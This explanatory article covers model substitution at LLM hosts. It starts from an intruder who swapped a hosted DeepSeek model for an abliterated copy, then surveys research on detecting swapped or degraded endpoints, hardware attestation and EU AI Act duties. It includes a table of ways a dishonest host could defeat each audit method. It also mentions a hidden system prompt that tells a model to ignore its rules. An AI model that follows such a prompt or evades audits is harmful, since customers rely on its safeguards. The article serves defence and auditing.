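Prime Intellect published its notice on November 19, nine days after the swap ended, on a page tagged to keep it out of search results. The company says it contacted every affected customer. OpenRouter also emailed those who had reached the endpoint through its service. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them, the developer Theo of T3 Chat, publicly posted the email, which said that "an attacker with administrative access made the swap", a detail missing from the notice. Faisal also reports that traffic began returning to the original model at 05:38 UTC on November 10, so for almost an hour customers may have received answers from either model. People using a product built on the endpoint had to rely on the product's maker to tell them about the swap.

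The notice omits how the intruder got in, how anyone discovered the swap and how many requests the altered model answered. It mentions that the intruder used a proxy, a program that passes traffic along, but describes only what the proxy didn't do. Prime Intellect says it recovered every version of the proxy and that none read or copied customers' requests. It also found no sign that the intruder had reached other machines or models.

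Nobody may ever know how many harmful answers there were. Prime Intellect doesn't keep customers' requests, which protects their privacy but also prevents the company from searching for questions the original model would have refused. It advised customers who depended on the model's refusals to review their outputs from those days, which only those who kept their own records can do.

### Why checks on files would not have helped

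DeepSeek's published files never changed, so anyone who hashed them would have found a match. Prime Intellect's customers had no file to hash, and an intruder who controls a server can make it report any model name.

Prime Intellect could have hashed the weights on its own machines, which might have caught a careless intruder. But an intruder with administrative access could turn off the check or replace the expected hash, unless the check ran on a separate machine that the intruder couldn't reach. Checking a signature has the same weakness.

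A test of whether the running model was derived from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would have been falsely reassuring, because an abliterated model is a derivative of the original and should pass.

Tests of ability could have misled customers too. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, lists two official versions, from September 9 and October 17. They have the same configuration and tokenizer and differ only in their weights. DeepSeek reports that the October version scored 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 31.2. A customer who monitored only such scores might have reported a problem when a host installed the official update, then missed the attack. A few dozen harmful prompts would have exposed the swap, and hardware evidence of which weights were loaded might have too.

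### Unofficial resellers

Customers may not know how many companies handle their requests. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos baited about two million prompts to AI services with login keys to empty accounts. Any use of a key showed that someone had read that prompt. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos found intruders stealing prompts at three hosts, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Resellers had also used some of the keys. The method can't show whether anyone has changed the model that answers a prompt.

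OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosts after the research. It had not named them as of December 1, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter is also checking whether hosts forward requests to third parties. A host that does this acts as a reseller, and its customers depend on a company they may never have heard of.

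Some resellers sell access to models in places where the developers don't offer them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*. The services sell access through their own accounts and don't disclose where they send the requests. In papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, the researchers found 92 projects whose code called a language model through an API, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other code that used the same addresses, and repeated the search with each new service they found. They identified 17 services in all, which had appeared in 187 research papers. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four have since closed.

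The researchers tested only three of the 17 resellers in depth, choosing popular ones that offered the models they wanted. They checked eight models at each, or 24 endpoints in total, using LLMmap, a program that identifies a model by asking it a set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the right model only loosely. These results cover endpoints at three resellers, so they don't show what share of resellers cheat.

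| Advertised model | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324, another DeepSeek version | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without reasoning first | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
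| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |

In the last four cases, the match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised. A dishonest seller has little reason to supply a better model, so these may be mix-ups or mistaken matches. But one reseller charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it could probably afford to supply the newer model.

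Zhang and colleagues checked their method on six endpoints they set up themselves, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. At that rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so chance doesn't explain the eleven it flagged. A second, statistical test found a difference from the official endpoint in 40 of 66 comparisons.

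LLMmap seems less reliable at identifying the replacement. The two GPT-5 endpoints that it matched to GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model with nine billion weights could hardly score that high, so the resellers were probably running a stronger model, or even GPT-5 itself with changes that caused LLMmap to misidentify it.

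The largest loss of quality was in a model that passed the identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions on a medical exam correctly through Google's endpoint, but about 37% through each of three resellers. On a legal test, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers than through Google. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have used the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. But the three resellers' losses were almost identical, so they may instead have shared a supplier or all mishandled the same setting.

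Other results varied widely. One reseller's versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner each lost about 40 points on AIME 2025, while another reseller's average loss in mathematics and science was under three points.

The resellers' versions sometimes gave more harmful answers than the official models and sometimes less harmful ones. The researchers disguised harmful requests in several ways and scored how harmful the answers were. When the characters in a request were reversed, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resellers' versions about 0.67, which may just mean that the resellers' versions were worse at decoding the text. With another disguise, one reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04, compared with 0.02 for OpenAI's. A researcher who tested these attacks through a reseller could therefore publish incorrect results about the model named in the paper.

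Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy across 24 endpoints. That sample is too small to support their conclusion that price can't serve as a sign of quality. Their estimate is also consistent with resellers that charge twice the official price losing nearly six points less accuracy than those that charge the official price.

### Hosts that run the right model badly

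A host can run the right open-weight model and still get worse results than the model's developer does. Moonshot AI investigated this after users complained about Kimi K2's tool calls, which are requests for another program to do something, such as look up an order. A tool call has to follow an exact format, or the other program can't use it.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host. It measures how often the model calls a tool on the same occasions as it does through Moonshot's own endpoint, using an F1 score, and what share of the calls have the right format. Because answers vary, even Moonshot's endpoint doesn't fully agree with itself. It averaged 84% in repeated runs of the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, so Moonshot accepts any host that scores above 80%. These are some of the results from November 2025:

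| Host or software | Agreement on when to call a tool | Calls in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | Acceptable | 100% |
| vLLM | Acceptable | 76.00% |
| SGLang | Acceptable | 73.13% |
| Baseten | Acceptable | 72.49% |
| Together | Acceptable | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 84.47% |

vLLM and SGLang are free serving programs, not hosts. Baseten, Together and two other hosts got 72–73% of calls in the right format, close to the results for the free software. The likeliest explanation is that they were running such software with its faults uncorrected, not that four companies had secretly swapped the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* supports this. It describes a programmer's attempt to match Moonshot's results with vLLM's default setup, in which tool calling turned out to be "broken".

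Moonshot recommends that hosts use newer software, correct the labels on earlier tool calls and force the output into the required format. Its own endpoint corrects the labels automatically before the text reaches the model, a fix that isn't in the downloadable weights. Forcing the format can hide other differences. Groq's calls were all in the right format, but its copy too often made a call when Moonshot's didn't, or didn't make one when Moonshot's did.

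Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many odd results to incorrect settings for randomness. Lower precision is another possible cause, but short tests can miss it. Moonshot's new, broader set of tests includes long mathematics problems, which can reveal damage from quantization. Running the full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, so few customers will do it often. The operator of Glama, a router, wrote on Hacker News that it had dropped all outside hosts because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". The comment gave no figures, so it is weak evidence.

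Moonshot AI has a commercial interest in these comparisons, and its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) promotes the company's own endpoint alongside the results. However, Moonshot has published the testing program and half of the requests, so a host that disputes its score can repeat much of the test.

### What a reseller gains by diverting a fifth of requests

Suppose a reseller offers Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, which it buys from a host. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists one host that charged $0.70 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens in October. LLM Reference's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter* (2026) gives September prices of $0.15 and $0.60 for the DeepSeek model, which is smaller than Kimi K3.

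If each request has 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, a million requests to Kimi K3 cost the reseller $700 for input and $7,500 for output, or $8,200 in total. The same requests to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $450. If the reseller secretly sends a share *q* of the requests to the cheaper model, it saves

*q* × ($8,200 − $450)

For a fifth of the requests, this is $1,550. The effect on the reseller's profit depends on what it charges:

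| | Honest reseller | Reseller that diverts a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a million requests | $8,200 | $6,650 |
| Profit if it charges $9,000 | $800 | $2,350 |
| Profit if it charges $7,500 | −$700 | $850 |

A reseller charging $9,000 can nearly triple its profit by cheating. If it cut its price to $7,500, it would still earn slightly more than an honest reseller charging $9,000, while an honest reseller that matched the lower price would lose money. Zhang and colleagues compare this with a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and honest sellers struggle to compete. Automatic routing could make the problem worse. If the cheating reseller at $7,500 and the honest one at $9,000 were competing hosts on OpenRouter, its default rule would send 44% more requests to the cheating one.

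The reseller may run little risk of getting caught, since a customer who sends one test question has an 80% chance of reaching the real Kimi K3. The reseller could also divert only easy questions, where customers are less likely to notice a difference, but this would save less money because the answers are often short.

### Fraud, economy, error and attack

A customer who discovers a substitution has to decide whether to complain, change suppliers or warn its own users. The right response depends partly on why the substitution happened:

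| Kind | Intent | What the seller discloses | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | To charge for one model and supply another | A false name | Change suppliers, seek a refund and redo work that depended on the named model |
| Economy | To run the named model more cheaply | Sometimes the lower precision or reduced settings | Require a certain precision, or pay for a better copy |
| Error | None | Nothing, because the seller doesn't know | Report the fault so that the seller can correct it |
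| Attack | The intruder's, which may be unknown | Nothing until the seller finds out | Remove the intruder, restore the weights, warn customers and review the answers |

The same model can be a legitimate product if the seller discloses what it is. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* sells access to an abliterated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash under a name that ends in "abliterated". The model may behave much like the one at Prime Intellect, but its customers have chosen it and can add their own safeguards.

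Disclosure also separates legitimate cost-cutting from fraud. A host that sells a 4-bit copy labeled as 4-bit is offering a cheaper product, but one that labels the same copy as 8-bit is deceiving its customers. If the host doesn't state the precision, whether it is deceiving them depends on what else it has promised. A host may not know that its tool calls are faulty until it sees Moonshot's results, but if it then leaves the fault in place to save money, the error has become deliberate.

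The companies in a chain can also have different intentions. A reseller might pay for GPT-5, receive something else from its supplier and pass on the answers in good faith. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the term "deceptive model claim" for a mismatch between the advertised name and the evidence, without concluding that the reseller meant to deceive. The resellers, or a supplier they shared, could have caused the poor medical answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash by deliberately saving money or by using a faulty setting. An investigator would need the companies' invoices and server settings to find out which, and customers can't see those.

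## How to tell which model is answering

Customers can check which model a host is running by comparing its answers with those of a model they trust. This doesn't require the host's cooperation, but the result is only a probability, and a host that recognises the test can send it to the right model. A host can also offer proof of what it ran, using special hardware or records that an outsider can check. Such proof is harder to fake, but the host must be willing to provide it.

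### Comparing two sets of answers

The null hypothesis is that *P* = *Q* for every prompt, where *P* is the reference model's probability distribution over answers and *Q* is the endpoint's. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, often 5%, and wants as much power as possible, meaning the highest probability of detecting a real difference. A test with low power will usually pass a swapped model, so a pass means little unless the tester knows the power.

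Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, framed the problem this way and designed a test that needs only text:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. In the main experiments, each one gave the model 100 characters of a Wikipedia article to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the reference model and ten from the endpoint, at the same temperature.
3. For any two answers to the same prompt, count the positions where they have the same token.
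4. Average these counts for pairs of reference answers (*A*), pairs of endpoint answers (*B*) and mixed pairs (*C*), then compute *A* + *B* − 2*C*.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recompute the score. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real grouping.

If the models are the same, mixed pairs match as often as the others and the score is close to 0. If *A* is 12, *B* is 14 and *C* is 11, the score is 4. The shuffles show whether chance could explain a score that high.

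With 250 answers from each side, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized copies and copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. Gao and colleagues then spent less than a dollar per test to check 31 endpoints at nine companies selling access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released.

Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the test doesn't show why an endpoint differs or whether its answers are worse, and the score was only moderately related to accuracy on programming problems. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company didn't see the results before publication.

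A host might notice someone sending the same prompt ten times. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt only once and use prompts from real conversations:

1. Send 100 prompts to the endpoint, and run the reference model 100 times on each.
2. Score every answer by how unusual its tokens are for the reference model. At each step, the most probable token has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks.
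3. Find where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 reference answers to the same prompt. If it scores higher than 73 of them, its position is 0.73. A random number settles ties.
4. Check whether the 100 positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint runs the reference model, about ten positions should fall in each tenth of the range. If it runs a quantized copy that chooses slightly odder words, too many will be near 1. To measure the unevenness, the tester sorts the *n* positions from lowest to highest and computes

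*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ (*r*ᵢ − (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*))²

where *r*ᵢ is the *i*th position in the sorted list. With 100 prompts, perfectly even positions would be 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on. The formula adds up the squared distances from those values, and a large total is evidence of a different model.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a substitute model from none to all, and averaged each test's power (its chance of detecting the substitution) over that range. For 4-bit copies of three models, their test averaged 39%, 59% and 64%, compared with 21%, 50% and 63% for model equality testing. For 8-bit copies, neither test averaged more than 16%, so both would usually miss this very common kind of quantization. A hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its rules was much easier to detect, with averages of 86–90%.

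Trivial differences can also trigger these tests. Model equality testing flagged Hugging Face's endpoint for a Mistral model in every trial. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one place. After they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in about 21% of trials. Their own test was much less sensitive to the missing space, but it requires the model's weights, so someone checking a host of Kimi K2.5 would need enough hardware to run a model with about a trillion weights.

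### Watching one endpoint over time

A customer who only wants to know whether a model has changed can compare the endpoint's current answers with its past ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and request a single token, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several requests and use a permutation test to check whether the averages have changed. On small open-weight models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

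Researchers watched 189 endpoints at ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without the companies' records, outsiders can't tell how many of the 37 suspected changes were real.

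*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that detects model changes from output text alone. The team avoided relying on log probabilities because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned them. The method uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. Because of rounding differences, the answer varies between requests even at temperature 0. A slight change in the weights can break the tie and make the answer constant.

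To find such prompts, the tester sends many very short ones three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. A later check sends five of these prompts three times each. If the two tied tokens were equally likely and nothing has changed, the three answers to any one prompt will match a quarter of the time, but each of the five prompts will give three matching answers in only about one check in a thousand. If a change has broken all five ties, the three answers to each prompt will match in every check.

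Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In the experiments, model equality testing cost $67 a year to reach nearly the same accuracy. The researchers also watched 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. A public notice confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion weights.

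These methods are cheap enough for a customer to run constantly, but they can't identify what caused a change or detect an endpoint that ran the wrong model from the beginning. They also depend on settings that developers are withdrawing, so neither would work as designed on a model such as GPT-6 Astra.

### Testing resellers of closed models

Nobody outside the developer can run a closed model's weights, but a tester can compare a reseller's endpoint with the developer's own. Zhang and colleagues did this with model equality testing in their audit of unofficial resellers. They warn that passing the test doesn't prove a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

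*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure facts to test whether a reseller is serving the official model. The test needs questions that one model answers with the same number every time, even if the number is wrong, while other models give different numbers. These questions are harder than the year the Second World War ended, which almost every model knows, but easier than the height of a village church, which almost none can reliably give. The tester collects such questions for the official model, asks them again to measure how often it disagrees with its earlier answers, and then counts how often the reseller's model disagrees with those answers. Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with its own earlier answers on 4.3% of 681 questions, while a model sold under that name on one reseller's platform disagreed on 47.9%.

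In trials with 16 models, the test detected all 155 substitutions that a seller might have a financial or practical reason to make. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model, or in 28 later ones. With only 44 such trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. Testing GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model in the study, cost about 67 cents once the questions were ready. The test flagged seven of 28 endpoints on six resellers' platforms, and six of those seven were labelled as Claude models.

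Fang and colleagues also ran genuine models with ordinary changes to their system prompts, temperatures and supporting documents. Model equality testing raised an alarm in 29 of 30 trials, while their own test raised none. Those 29 alarms were correct by the standard of model equality testing, because a model with a new system prompt does behave differently. Which test is better depends on whether the customer wants to detect any change in behaviour or only a different model. A test of factual memory would probably have missed the altered copy at Prime Intellect, since removing a model's refusals shouldn't change which facts it can recall.

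A reseller that swaps only some requests is harder to catch. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask endpoints for random numbers. Language models are poor at choosing them, and their biases differ. Suppose the substitute gives a telltale answer with probability *q*, while the advertised model almost never gives it. If a share *ε* of requests goes to the substitute, a tester who sends *m* requests will see no telltale answer with probability (1 − *εq*)ᵐ. To keep that probability below *δ*, the tester needs about

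*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*)

requests. If *ε* is 5%, *q* is 90% and *δ* is 5%, that is 67 requests. Halving the share of swapped requests only doubles the number. In the experiments, a typical pair of models needed about 64 requests at a share of 5%, and 16 at a share of 20%.

If the two models give the same answers with slightly different frequencies, the tester has to detect a small change in how often each answer appears. Halving the share of requests that go to the substituted model then roughly quadruples the number of requests the tester needs to send.

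The practical version of the test was less sensitive. With 80 requests and 30% of traffic swapped, it detected 85% of substitutions on average, excluding 54 of the 272 model pairs because they were too similar. Zhang, Zhang and Qin report a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, but Fang and colleagues got false alarms in four of 16 trials of the same method. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, though they used the released code. A dishonest reseller could also easily recognise 80 requests for random numbers.

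*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes that a trusted auditor use secret verification material to check the reasoning summaries that some hosted models show users.

### A host that tries to pass

Most hosts that run a model badly aren't trying to hide it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked what would happen if a host did try, and found weaknesses in every method they examined:

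| Method | What they found | How a host could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a program to recognise the model's writing | It told 8-bit copies from originals about 50% of the time, no better than guessing | Use a quantized copy |
| Ask the model what it is | Models gave their family or developer, but not reliably their size or precision | Add a system prompt with a false name |
| Model equality testing | For smaller models, power against 8-bit copies was below 20% | With larger models, send only a fifth of requests to the copy, which cuts power to about 5% |
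| Standard benchmarks | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit copy 77.8% | Send known test questions to the real model |
| Compare answers word for word at temperature 0 | No answer from the hosts exactly matched one from the researchers' own copy, in 100 prompts | None needed, as honest hosts fail too |
| Compare log probabilities | The strongest evidence, but the values varied with hardware and software | Stop returning them |

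The 5% in the third row is the test's false-alarm rate, so the test flagged the mixed endpoint no more often than it would flag an honest host's endpoint. The test can also flag honest hosts because they use different processors and serving software. A tester who sets a stricter threshold for flagging, to avoid accusing them, will miss more quantized copies.

Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test was reliable against a determined host, and recommended using hardware to prove which model is running. Later tests address part of this problem. Border inputs can reveal very small changes in a model, and questions about obscure facts can detect some partial swaps. Fang and colleagues also generate new questions for each model, which makes a test harder to recognise. A host can still treat a suspected tester differently from its other customers, so outside tests are good at finding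 errors and careless cost-cutting but much less reliable for detecting fraud.

### How many prompts would have exposed the altered DeepSeek model?

A test designed to look for a particular kind of change can work much better than a general test. In one of Prime Intellect's tests, the original DeepSeek V4.1 Flash complied with 2% of harmful requests, while the intruder's copy complied with 99%.

Suppose a customer sends three such prompts and the endpoint complies with all of them. The probability of this is 0.02³, or 0.000008, if the original is answering, and 0.99³, or about 0.97, if the copy is. That result is about 121,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original, whereas a benchmark of the models' abilities would not have distinguished them.

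If only 5% of requests reach the copy, the endpoint complies with

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 99% = 6.85%

of harmful prompts. Three prompts are no longer enough, and the tester has to count compliances in a larger sample. The table gives the smallest sample that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% and detects the swap at least 80% of the time:

| Share of requests swapped | Rate of compliance | Prompts needed | Compliances that raise an alarm |
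|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 21.4% | 13 | 2 or more |
| 5% | 6.85% | 97 | 5 or more |
| 1% | 2.97% | About 1,550 | About 41 or more |

For the 5% swap, the exact false-alarm rate is 4.6% and the power is 80.2%. A customer who ran this test every day would get about 17 false alarms a year. Using about 350 prompts would reduce the false-alarm rate to one in a thousand and raise the power to 95%, and would still cost very little at the DeepSeek model's prices.

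The calculation assumes that the tester draws prompts at random from a large set. If the original always complies with the same two prompts, getting it to comply with one of them three times doesn't show that the model was swapped. The calculation also assumes that the intruder sends requests to the copy at random. An intruder could instead redirect only one customer's requests, and testing from any other account would not reveal the swap.

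The customer also has to know which change to look for, because a set of harmful prompts wouldn't reveal a copy that refuses normally but writes insecure code. The customer can run a cheap general check every hour, such as the one with border inputs, and send more specific prompts when it raises an alarm.

### Proof from the hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter it. Intel and AMD build this protection into some of their processors, and NVIDIA into its recent AI chips. When the protected software starts, the processor computes a hash of what it has loaded, called a measurement, and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip. The customer's software checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the measurement matches a published value. If both checks pass, it encrypts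 the prompt so that only the protected software can read it.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that the encryption used in private inference still works when a customer goes through a reseller, because the reseller passes on a prompt it can't read. The customer can then check the machine that answers without trusting the reseller. OpenAI said in November that it was testing a service of this kind.

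A signed measurement can prove which model is answering only if it covers the weights as well as the software. If it covers only the software, an intruder could change the weights on the disk and the signature would remain valid. The protected software can prevent this by hashing the weights as it loads them and refusing any that don't match an expected hash included in the measurement. At Prime Intellect, such a check would probably have stopped the altered copy from loading. If the intruder had removed the check, the measurement would have changed, and any customer whose software compared it with the published value would have noticed the change.

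Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA chip with and without the protection. Total output fell by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one request at a time. Customers waited 9–16% longer for the first token. The slowdown might differ for a large model spread over many chips, but for a busy host these slowdowns are small.

A published value is useful only if everyone sees the same one. Otherwise a company could show one customer a special value that matches a machine with altered software. A public log like Sigstore's prevents this by recording every permitted version. Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run some of its devices' AI features. It publishes the measurement of each version of the server software in the log, and its devices send requests only to servers whose measurements appear there. Apple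 could still publish a harmful version, but researchers could find it in the log. Miller adds that if the log also keeps the signed certificates, auditors can find out later what was running on a particular day.

The main weakness is that the host has physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail by attaching a device to the connection between a processor and its memory. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys that Intel's processors use to sign measurements. Someone with such a key can sign a false measurement on an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD don't design these protections to withstand such physical attacks. The hardware therefore protects well against an intruder who breaks in over the internet, but less well against a host willing to tamper with its own machines.

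The protection also covers only the checked software. Miller reports that OpenRouter removed three hosts after stolen prompts came to light, apparently including one that runs models only on protected hardware.

### Recomputing a sample of the answers

Another way to check a host is to repeat some of its work. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a method in which the host, while producing an answer, records a short code summarising the largest of the numbers the model calculates on the way to each token. A checker with the same weights later runs the model on the same text and compares its numbers with the code. Unlike ordinary hashes, TOPLOC's codes stay similar when the numbers are similar, so the checker can allow for rounding differences. In the experiments, the method always detected a different model, prompt or precision.

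The host has to produce the code before it knows whether anyone will check that answer, so it gains nothing by recognising a test. Suppose the host sends 5% of requests to another model and the checker later recomputes 100 answers chosen at random. If every swapped answer fails the comparison, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The random choice matters because a host that could predict which answers would be checked would swap only the others.

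*DiFR* (2025) describes a version that needs no extra record. The host and the checker use the same seed for the random choice of tokens, so the answer is almost completely predictable and the checker can replay it. This adds no work for the host. Customers can already check open-weight models this way by sending requests at temperature 0, which requires no seed.

TOPLOC puts most of the burden on the checker, who, as *TensorCommitments* (2026) points out, needs the model's weights and a lot of memory on AI chips. Checking only one answer in a thousand would take little computation, but the checker would still need a machine that can run the model. TensorCommitments instead has the host commit to its weights and intermediate results in a short coded form, so a customer can verify a few proofs without running the whole model.

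Closed models are the hardest to check because the developer won't share the weights. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle solve this by showing that a calculation was correct without revealing the numbers in it, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that one such system took several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. *FlashProve-Next* (November 2026) aims to make proofs that anyone can check on an ordinary processor, while the host keeps its usual software and reveals neither the weights nor the size of the model. The proof would tie each answer to a configuration that the developer had committed to in advance, including any hidden prompts. It would allow small shares of the calculations and tokens to break the rules, so it wouldn't guarantee every token.

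If developers adopted such proofs, a customer could check that a snapshot hadn't changed. But a proof of which weights ran, like a valid signature on a file, doesn't show that the weights are free of backdoors.

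## Who must give notice, re-test and answer for a change

Most ways of detecting a model change work only after the new model has begun answering customers. A warning beforehand would be more useful, but only the company making the change can give one. The case for requiring such warnings rests on this argument:

1. An organisation approves an AI system on the strength of tests of one version.
2. Changing the model weakens that evidence.
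3. The company able to change the model is often not the organisation that holds the approval.
4. Nothing obliges the first to tell the second.
5. So an approval can lose its basis without its holder noticing.

"Approval" here covers both a regulator's clearance of a medical device and a bank committee's decision to let an assistant talk to customers.

### How much an approval depends on the tested version

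Approvals rarely rest on tests alone. A hospital may also rely on doctors to read every summary before it enters a patient's record, so a worse model may mainly add to the doctors' work rather than harm patients. But organisations often use test results to decide how much checking they need. A committee that saw two errors in 1,000 answers might ask staff to read only one answer in fifty. If a new model makes 20 errors in 1,000, about ten times as many errors will get past the same check.

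One objection to the second premise is that small updates preserve most of the evidence. Sometimes this can be proved. If a model passed 98% of a bank's tests, and the new version is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the old one on each test prompt, its expected pass rate is at least 97%. Repeating every test would then be wasteful.

However, someone has to measure that distance on prompts like the bank's rather than rely on a supplier's impression that the change is small. OpenAI, for example, expected the GPT-4o update that turned out to be sycophantic to be minor. A safer premise is that a change weakens the evidence by an unknown amount until someone tests the new version. A bank that doesn't know about the change has no reason to run that test.

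The third premise is true of most companies that call an endpoint, but not of a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines. Even at such a company, the engineers who update the serving software may not know which committee approved the system or what tests that committee ran.

### Changes under the EU AI Act

The fourth premise concerns law and contracts, and the EU AI Act nearly contradicts it for "high-risk" systems, which include those that score people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. The Act places most duties on a system's provider, the company that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can therefore be the provider of the whole system.

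Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it meets requirements including those for accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

If a lender's scoring system continues to learn after release, the provider can describe the expected changes in the original assessment, and those changes won't count as substantial modifications. That description wouldn't cover a host's unexpected replacement of the underlying model, but the replacement would require a new assessment only if it affected compliance or the system's purpose.

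Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider generally has to supply information and technical access. A company that supplies a component of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the provider on the information and help that the provider needs to comply. The Act doesn't explicitly require the agreement to include advance notice of changes. A provider could reasonably argue that it can't comply without such notice, but it would have to get the supplier to accept the term.

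Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to prepare documentation for companies that build on their models and to keep it up to date. It must cover each model's abilities, its limitations and how to integrate it. This duty does not require developers to warn anyone before a change. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. A host that only quantizes a model may not count as a developer.

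Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes its provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for any other. A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification.

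Few modifiers will cross it. Engineers often estimate training computation as

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on 20,000 conversations of 500 tokens each takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold.

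The amount of computation a modification uses is therefore a poor guide to whether it matters to users. In Seth and colleagues' experiment, 8,000 medical conversations were enough to make a model refuse far fewer harmful requests. The computation threshold may still be sensible for its narrower purpose, since it spares thousands of small modifiers from duties designed for large developers. A change that uses little computation can also count as a substantial modification of a high-risk system, because that test doesn't depend on computation.

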